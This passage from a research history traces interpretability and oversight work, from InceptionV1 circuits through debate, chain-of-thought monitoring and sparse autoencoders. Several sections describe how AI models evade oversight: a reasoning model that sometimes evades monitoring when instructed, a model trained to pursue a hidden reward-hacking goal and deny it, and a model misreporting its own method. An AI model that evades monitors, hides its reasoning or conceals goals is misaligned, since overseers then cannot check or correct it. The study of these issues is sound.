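Later layers contained more elaborate circuits. InceptionV1 detects dog heads along two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. Each path suppresses the other, and a later neuron combines them to detect a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because a cruder detector could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. When the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

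In the car circuit, a single neuron in one of the middle layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The network then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This is strange, because the obvious next step would be a better car detector.

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team concluded that such neurons do not always result from a failure to separate concepts, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A photograph rarely shows both a car and a dog, so later layers can usually separate the two signals.

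The observation supports the claim that the network mixes features it has already separated. It is weaker evidence for why the network does this, because the team did not show that the network was short of neurons or that mixing features improved its performance. Researchers at the company Goodfire reexamined these circuits in 2026 and interpreted them differently.

Superposition was a serious problem for the project. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. *Zoom In* suggested either "unfolding" a network, so that each mixed neuron becomes several pure ones, or training networks that do not mix features.

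### How much of the network the team had explained

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The team had spent months on some neurons and only a few minutes on many others. The figures don't cover the connections between neurons. Olah wrote in his slides that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network" and proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field.

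The evidence for universality was weaker. The team had seen curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The team called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only simple features. Olah also mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, which counted against the wider hope of finding them everywhere. Universality mattered because without it, researchers would have to start again with every important new model instead of compiling something like a periodic table of visual features.

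### Testing the explanations on people

Sceptics suspected that researchers published only the neurons that made sense, and that feature visualisations looked more informative than they were. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested both suspicions on InceptionV1. They showed people images that strongly excited one unit, and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. People who had seen feature visualisations were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but those who had seen ordinary photographs were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

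The same experiment partly addressed the complaint about selected examples. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Feature visualisations also showed no clear advantage over other aids in helping people separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Defenders of the method could argue that this is where it should help most, since a photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog and so cannot show which of them the unit needs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch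 covered, and asked which would excite the unit more. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 68% with feature visualisations, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other aids. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, later found that networks process feature visualisations largely along different paths from natural images.

These results weaken the case for the method more than they weaken the team's claims about neurons. The Clarity team had always used photographs too, and its case for curve detectors also rested on the weights and the rebuilt network. The 92% score even modestly supports the first claim, because people could not have predicted the behaviour of units that followed no recognisable pattern. But the case for the thousands of neurons that nobody studied as closely depended much more on looking at pictures.

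Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the closest test of Olah's curve in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They gave the photograph task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine image networks that ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. When people had photographs to learn from, they scored about 80% on every network. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder.

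In two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones. Scores fell sharply, almost to chance with feature visualisations. People had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it usually behaves. This fits the *Curve Detectors* study, where the neuron's meaning was clear when it responded strongly and much less clear when it responded weakly.

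This is evidence against the rising part of the curve, at least for single neurons. It does not contradict Olah's original observation, because AlexNet was not among the nine networks. The larger networks may also have had clearer features that were spread across many neurons. If so, Olah's theory could still be right, but reading a network neuron by neuron would be the wrong way to find its concepts.

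### Why the team turned to language models

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and, with some of his colleagues, helped found Anthropic, a company that would work on large models and their safety. The team had not finished studying InceptionV1 when he left. The human study of nine networks came more than two years later, so it cannot explain the move.

One reason to move on from vision models was an objection Olah had been hearing since at least 2019. People granted that he was making progress on those models, but said the approach would fail on models that were much larger, made plans or used language. Answering them required work on such models. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called the worry about scale very reasonable. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the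 largest language models had hundreds of billions.

He was still optimistic. He thought large models might be easier to understand in some ways, and that recurring patterns such as the rotated copies could save a lot of work. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay many people to inspect a model by hand. Researchers might also find larger structures, as anatomists find organs made of cells, and focus on those that mattered for safety.

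His team's last major study at OpenAI had given him some encouragement. The team examined CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found neurons much more abstract than those in InceptionV1. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Another responded to the colour yellow and the words "lemon" and "banana". But the *Alignment Newsletter* pointed out that the researchers found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there.

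Language models also had the kind of fault Olah most wanted to understand. He told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes answered a question incorrectly but got it right when it was phrased differently. He worried that a more capable model might behave well for the wrong reasons, and that developers could test only for problems they had thought of. Ideally, researchers would understand everything in such a model. If they couldn't, he hoped they could understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was manipulating someone, or at least catch some problems before release.

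## OpenAI's oversight research: supervising models without reading them

While Olah's team at OpenAI studied an image network neuron by neuron, colleagues looked for ways to supervise a model without understanding its insides. Much of their work grew out of an argument Paul Christiano made in 2016, before he joined the company. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), then moved to the Alignment Research Center, which seeks explanations of networks for algorithms, rather than people, to use.

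### Christiano's premise

Christiano thought there was a better than 10% chance that developers would build AGI by scaling up existing learning methods, and he called this "prosaic" AGI. They might do so without learning anything new about how intelligence works, or anything that made alignment easier. He therefore wanted alignment methods that would work on such a system even if its makers did not understand it.

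He thought researchers could start right away, because their existing proposals hardly depended on a network's exact design. Even if every design needed its own alignment method, researchers could work on the most likely design. If that design had a one-in-five chance of being the right one, knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most five times as efficient. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research would be worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

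Some researchers at MIRI believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had a convincing argument for this, since such an argument would have to rule out every possible method. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would also be valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to change course. His first point is fair, but the second is weaker than it seems, since years of failed attempts would not prove that a problem has no solution.

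### Iterated amplification, step by step

Human feedback is the simplest way to supervise a model without knowing how it produces its outputs. People rate the outputs, and training reinforces the kinds they rate highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to an ordinary language model 100 times its size. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of people's time. But the method fails once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

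*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complex for people to judge directly. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the model in training, and the model then learns to give the resulting answer by itself. To compare two plans for a city's transit system, for example, the person might ask one copy about costs, another about which neighbourhoods each plan serves and a third about risks, and weigh the replies.

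They tested the idea on puzzles. In one, a fixed rule moves 64 items around, and the question is where an item ends up after as many as 63 rounds. Suppose the rule moves whatever is in position 1 to position 4, and likewise 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3 and 3 to 5. Training then goes as follows:

1. At first the model answers at random. The expert can look up the result of a single round, and so can answer questions about two or three rounds without help.
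2. The model trains on those answers until it can give them directly.
3. The expert moves on to questions about four to seven rounds. To find where position 1 leads after five, the expert asks the model where it leads after two (position 2), asks where position 2 leads after another two (position 3), and looks up the last round (position 5).
4. The model trains on these longer answers. The expert can now use it for questions about 8 to 15 rounds, and so on up to 63.

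To save the expert's time, a second network learned to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines replies. It needed about 7,000 examples from the expert for this puzzle. Networks that learned the study's five puzzles from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, far too many for a human expert to supply. Amplification took only slightly more training steps than learning from correct answers, but about twice as much computation per question.

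The "expert" in these experiments was a short program, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results could not show whether people can split up messy real questions. They were optimistic because organisations regularly outperform individuals, and because the copies need only help a little for the model to have something to learn from. Each answer depended on several easier ones, so accuracy fell slightly with every level. Experimenters can measure this loss on puzzles because they know the correct answers, but they have no such answers for a task like designing a transit plan.

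### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the human judge in a different way, by training two AI systems to win a debate against each other. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. The judge cannot count them but can check whether any single number is prime. Alice states a total for the whole range and a count for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that might take an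 astronomical time to solve but need only a moderate amount of memory. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which the judge was a network that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and the judge had no prejudices to exploit, but Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. They also worried that some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence rather than on one line of argument. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points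 out that the original proposal never formally analysed the game it described, and attempts to do so for superintelligent debaters.

### Unreadable, or just not worth relying on?

The inventors of these methods left the inside of the network alone because a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones, though the methods would also make sense to someone who believed that nobody will ever read a network. Irving and colleagues stressed for this reason that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents". Requiring networks to compute in some orderly way might make them weaker, and developers would then ignore the requirement.

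Christiano and colleagues made a similar point about amplification. The expert's sub-questions serve only to produce training data, and the finished model may handle a problem "holistically". They considered this an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece is often inefficient. It also means that the finished model can be opaque even when the training process is transparent.

Both groups still saw uses for a model's internals. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater, itself a machine, read the other's activations, which they thought would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, if not to refute. In 2018, Christiano named transparency as one of three ways to prevent rare but catastrophic failures, along with searching for inputs that cause them and proving mathematically that none exist. He reasoned that a harmful plan takes intelligence, and that only the parts of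 a network used in training become intelligent. An inspector could therefore concentrate on what the network does with its training data, without having to understand it in every conceivable situation.

Christiano expected that understanding a model's thoughts would require an overseer smarter than the model, and he hoped amplification would provide one. He also anticipated Yudkowsky's objection that training away the visible failures may leave the hidden ones. He advised developers who found even one potential catastrophe to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

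These researchers chose not to depend on reading networks, though Christiano hoped that reading them would work. Findings about features and circuits would be unlikely to change their approach, because interpretability would add a safeguard if it succeeded but their plans did not require it. Findings about people, such as whether judges can follow a long debate, mattered more to their work.

### OpenAI's 2022 plan

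By August 2022 OpenAI had based its alignment plan on this approach. It would train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the plan, doubted that anyone would soon find a solution that worked for AI of any ability. They wanted to build a system just capable enough to make faster progress on the problem than people could, and they expected people to find it easier to check the system's research than to do the research themselves.

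OpenAI's researchers had some evidence that AI assistance helps with checking. People found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. The benefit held even for summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong.

OpenAI acknowledged that the plan put too little emphasis on robustness and interpretability, "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in", and invited specialists to apply for jobs. Interpretability was short of staff because Olah and others had left to found Anthropic, which stopped most of the company's research on it, and most of his former team members who stayed had moved to other work. No published result about networks had persuaded OpenAI to drop interpretability.

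In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superhuman models, and interpretability returned to the plan as a check. The team would search automatically for problems in a model's behaviour and internals. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected machine learning to become very good at designing and running experiments. He counted how to make progress in interpretability among the bigger, higher-level questions.

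### Can a weak supervisor bring out what a strong model knows?

Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model to test this on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, substituted a small model for the human and a large model for the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, some of which were wrong. They also trained the large model on correct answers to get a ceiling for its performance.

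Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

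On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and GPT-4's own performance when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to strengthen GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even where they disagreed with the weaker model's labels, and the share recovered rose to nearly 80%. Later researchers have kept this three-way comparison, including in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

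The results were much worse for predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. This task matters more for alignment because training on human feedback depends on such predictions. No method worked well in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The experiment did involve a belief about what networks contain. Burns and colleagues expected a model that can write complicated code to represent internally whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to bring out that knowledge. The language results fit this belief, and the researchers obtained them without having to find the knowledge in the weights.

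Burns and colleagues gave two reasons the real problem may be harder. First, GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of human writing, which included human-level answers to this kind of question, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Second, a future model would be very good at predicting how people think and where they go wrong, so it might easily learn its supervisors' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 probably had no such familiarity with a small model's errors. The experiment also tested only whether weak labels can bring out the knowledge of a cooperative model. The student had no reason to hide its knowledge, and a deceptive model might respond quite differently.

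### OpenAI's attempts to look inside

In May 2023 OpenAI researchers, including Leike and two members of the old Clarity team, Cammarata and Goh, used GPT-4 to interpret neurons automatically in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given passages of text with one neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. They repeated this for about 300,000 neurons. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

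That is far below the share that Olah reported for InceptionV1, although the standards were very different. The low figure could mean that most neurons in a language model mix several features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Some neurons might respond to a single thing that can't be described in a short sentence. GPT-4 may also have been bad at explaining neurons, in which case we can learn little about GPT-2 XL from the figure.

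In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took up the suggestion in *Zoom In* to train networks that do not mix features. They trained small transformers in which almost every weight was zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the researchers could isolate a circuit small enough for a person to follow. These weight-sparse transformers need far more compute to train than ordinary networks of the same ability. They come closer than anything else OpenAI has published to the transparent alternative that MIRI failed to find, although they still learn by gradient descent. They are evidence that a network can be readable if its developers use the extra compute to train it this way, but they do not show how readable ordinary networks are.

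Gao has also argued that the field should keep full understanding as its goal even as others adopt more modest ones, partly because behavioural tests may not distinguish a scheming model from an honest one. He thinks researchers can measure their progress by checking whether the circuits they find become simpler while still accounting for what the model does. This goal is close to Olah's original ambition, but OpenAI's main plan does not rely on it. OpenAI has also held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability company.

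### Reading what a model writes as it thinks

OpenAI made its largest bet on supervising models through their chain of thought, which lies between behaviour and internals. Since 2024 its reasoning models have worked through problems in writing before they answer, mostly in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read the reasoning and look for signs of bad intentions. MIRI had hoped to produce something similar in its Visible Thoughts Project by having people write the thoughts, whereas reasoning models learn to write whatever helps them reach good answers.

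Monitoring the chain of thought requires no knowledge of weights or activations, but it rests on the belief that difficult thinking should show up in the text. Korbak (2025) explained why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so if a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak said "we were lucky", because ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to reason entirely in lists of numbers, so that people could judge them only by their behaviour.

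In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety and recommended more research on it. They also warned that the opportunity was fragile and that monitoring this reasoning, like every other known form of oversight, would miss some misbehaviour. The group included people with very different views of interpretability, which is understandable, because monitoring reasoning written in English is useful whether or not anyone learns to interpret a network's internals.

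In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI tries to train its models on the results of their reasoning but not on the reasoning itself, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it presentable.

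### Signs that the written record is thinning out

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this finding. Astra performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or which steps it took to solve a mathematics problem. The second model receives only Astra's written reasoning, only its actions, or everything.

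When nobody had asked Astra to avoid detection, its written reasoning was less useful to the second model than Sol's. Astra wrote less, left out more of the relevant evidence and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap was much smaller when both models wrote at length. It remained on a few tasks because Astra gave a reason for its answer that did not mention what had influenced it. Astra's actions alone were somewhat more revealing than Sol's, but a monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra.

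A model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra as better aligned than Sol and found that it violated security and safety restrictions less often. But OpenAI is now less able to check such judgements. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

Pachocki gave three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. They have also become much more capable when they don't write anything down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 also solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* also discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, a technique in which a network runs its activations through the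 same layers repeatedly. Any such design loosens the limit on unwritten steps that Korbak's argument depends on, although the post cautions that some people have read too much into OpenAI's use of it.

The argument still partly holds. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so tasks that are too hard to do without writing still leave a readable trace. But models seem to be getting better at doing difficult tasks without writing out their reasoning, and as they improve, a monitor that reads written reasoning will miss more.

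OpenAI has pledged not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. One option it names is monitoring activations. Pachocki wants to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals and combine them with monitors that read the text. A setback in oversight has thus given OpenAI a new reason to look inside its models, although there has been no matching breakthrough in reading them. Pachocki does not expect people to be able to read the whole network. He compares the study of AI's inner mechanisms to neuroscience, which has explained many small parts of the brain while its overall activity still "evades a description we can fully understand".

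## Anthropic: from superposition to safety investigations

Olah took his belief that neural networks are readable to Anthropic, where it became one of the company's main research bets. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that the founders made interpretability central to the company and applied it to language models. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues on the new team described their goal as reverse engineering transformers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their description as the field's original motivation.

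The team soon found some simple mechanisms. In small language models, certain attention heads look back to the last time the current word appeared and predict whatever followed it then. If a story has already mentioned "Vernon Dursley" and the text now reads "Vernon", these heads favour "Dursley". The team had less success with single neurons. A few stood for recognisable words or concepts, but Amodei described the vast majority as "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated ones. Olah's team concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit to study, though someone who took it to be the natural unit of a network could have concluded that language models have no readable parts.

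### One risky bet among several

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three kinds of scenario for how hard alignment will be, without committing to one. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are already largely enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn others. The company considered interpretability its most promising approach to the harder intermediate cases. For the easier ones, it expected to make substantial progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

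Anthropic argued that interpretability would be valuable even if better supervision produced a model that behaved well in tests designed to tempt it. Such a model might be safe or might be playing along, and Anthropic thought that telling these apart was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". On the separate question of whether interpretability would succeed, Anthropic cited the circuits in InceptionV1 and the mechanisms in small language models as encouraging evidence, but still called the project "a big, risky bet".

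The same document says that scaling up supervision may be the most promising way to train systems beyond human ability. Anthropic also promised to change direction if other work came to look more promising. Its spending on interpretability therefore does not show that its leaders thought networks were probably readable. Evan Hubinger, who joined the company after writing up Olah's views, was still reasoning in terms of different scenarios two years later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the name evhub, he used Olah's graph of how difficult alignment might be, and wrote that current models seemed pretty well aligned but future ones worried him.

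### Two features in one dimension

*Zoom In* had suggested that networks mix features to save neurons, but nobody had shown that training would produce such a thing. Elhage, Olah and colleagues built a network small enough to check, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It receives a list of feature values x, squeezes them into fewer dimensions by multiplying them by a matrix W, and then tries to recover the original list:

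output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the network stores only the difference between the features. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, it stores 0.8. The outputs are 0.8 and −0.8 before ReLU, and 0.8 and 0 after it, which matches the input. If only the second feature is active, at 0.6, the network stores −0.6 and correctly returns 0 and 0.6. But if both features are 0.8, they cancel, and the network returns 0 for both.

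This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then active on 0.25% of inputs, which is about 2.6% of the inputs where either is active. If an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average squared error from sharing the dimension is p²/3, where p is how often each feature is active. Storing one feature perfectly and always returning zero for the other gives an error of p/3. At 5%, sharing gives one-twentieth of that error. When both features are always active, sharing has no advantage, and storing one while always returning the average value of the other gives a lower error.

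Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn to make this trade-off during training. They gave a network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs like the one above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

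In another experiment, the network had ten features and five neurons. As the features became rarer, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several. When each feature was active between 5% and 8% of the time, the network stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. A person looking at any one of these neurons would see four unrelated features, even though the network as a whole is orderly.

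The researchers chose the features themselves, so the experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but not that it explains the neurons of a language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is unclear how much of the structure generalises to real models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequently used features may need cleaner directions. A concept such as sabotaging one's own developers is presumably rare in most training text, so if the structure does generalise, that concept would be one of the harder ones for safety researchers to isolate.

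### What happened to the original claim

*Zoom In* defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations. Superposition let the team keep this definition while no longer expecting that direction to often be a single neuron. They could still believe that networks compute with meaningful features joined into circuits, while accepting that neurons are mostly the wrong place to look for those features.

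A sceptic could fairly complain that this makes the belief hard to refute, because readable neurons count as confirmation and unreadable ones can be put down to superposition. But the hypothesis did make a prediction. If activations are sums of a few features from a long list, a program that searches for such a list should find directions that people can understand, even where the neurons make no sense.

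Anthropic had first tried to train networks whose features were separate. In June 2022 it reported that changing how neurons respond raised the share of neurons people could readily interpret from 35% to 60%, with almost no loss in performance. But the change seemed to make some features clearer by hiding others. The team then put more effort into separating the features of ordinary networks after training.

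### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. The decoder gives each entry a direction d of length 1 and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly, and the experimenter chooses λ to set the weight of this penalty.

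Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activation exactly by using the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone at strength 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes that feature slightly weaker than an exact reconstruction requires. With λ = 0.1, its best strength is 4.95 instead of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

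Nothing in this objective mentions people or meanings. It rewards short descriptions, and the researchers were betting that short descriptions would match concepts.

### The first test, and a much larger one

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of the researchers scored features and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. Scores were higher when the examples supported a confident, specific explanation and fit it consistently. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. One feature responded to Arabic script, for example, but no neuron clearly did.

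This result bears directly on the disagreement over structure, because a network whose neurons had looked like noise contained directions that a person could describe, in the form the superposition hypothesis predicted. But the network was tiny, and the rater worked on the project. It also remained unclear how many features there were to find. In a larger dictionary, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, split into three more specific ones. Features may therefore come in families, with no natural point at which to stop dividing them.

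In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al.) extended this work to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries for one middle layer. It included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, flattery and deception, and many features responded to the same idea in several languages or in pictures. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence than a list of examples because it shows that the feature affects the output. A deception feature shows only that the model represents deception, which it must do to follow a spy novel, and is not evidence that the model itself deceives.

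The same study found only some of the model's features. Those active on each token (a word or piece of a word), typically fewer than 300, left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Amodei's later figure of more than 30 million features in this model therefore seems to include the inactive entries, since only roughly 12 million were in use. Claude could list every London borough, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features with current methods would probably take more computing power than training the model had.

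Bushnaq (2024), writing from outside Anthropic, described a related problem in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. According to him, putting the best SAE of the time into a language model, so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activations, usually made the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. He thought few people noticed because researchers reported the damage on a linear scale, which hides the fact that a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. His claim was about SAEs in general and relied on extrapolation, and a poor reconstruction does not make the features an SAE does find meaningless. But an explanation that loses so much of the model's ability falls far short of Gabriel Goh's standard of a readable version that can replace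 the original.

### Following a thought from one feature to the next

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

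The researchers trained a substitute for the layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point, whereas this transcoder uses sparse features to predict, from a layer's input, what that layer and later ones will add. For any one prompt, the researchers then copy the original model's attention patterns and correct the substitute's errors, so that the patched version gives exactly the original output. This version is simple enough that they can calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. An attribution graph maps the strongest of these contributions.

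Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that, on this prompt, the model identified Texas as an intermediate step rather than relying on a memorised pairing of "Dallas" and "Austin".

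Another case matters more for oversight, because a supervisor who relied on the model's own explanation would have been wrong about its method. When the model added 36 and 59, one path approximated the answer while another determined that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

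The team got a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The transcoder with 30 million features had an average reconstruction error of about 22%. The corrections that make a graph reproduce the original output are unexplained, so they can hide an important step. Because the graphs take attention patterns as given, they also cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. Reading a single graph took hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs are strong evidence that a large model has some traceable steps, but much weaker evidence that people could trace most of what it does.

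### The search for a hidden goal

In 2025, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic version of the Clarity team's auditing game, in which one researcher alters a network and another looks for the change. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they gave a model the secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, which rate AI systems' outputs during training. They trained it on documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also learned to exploit quirks it had only read about. The researchers then trained it not to admit its aim.

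Four teams who did not know the aim tried to find it. The three that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used SAEs. They could take a feature that was active when the model gave an odd answer and find training documents that activated the same feature. These documents described the model's quirks.

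Amodei saw the exercise as practical experience in using interpretability to diagnose a flaw. It did not isolate what interpretability contributed, because the teams that could look inside the model could also search the documents that had caused the flaw, and a team could find the answer by searching alone. The game was also easier than the situation it represented, because a goal that arises by accident will not come with documents explaining it, even though developers have their own training data.

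### A forecast with a timing problem

In April 2025, shortly after these results, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. He compared it to an MRI scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with a model's other strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

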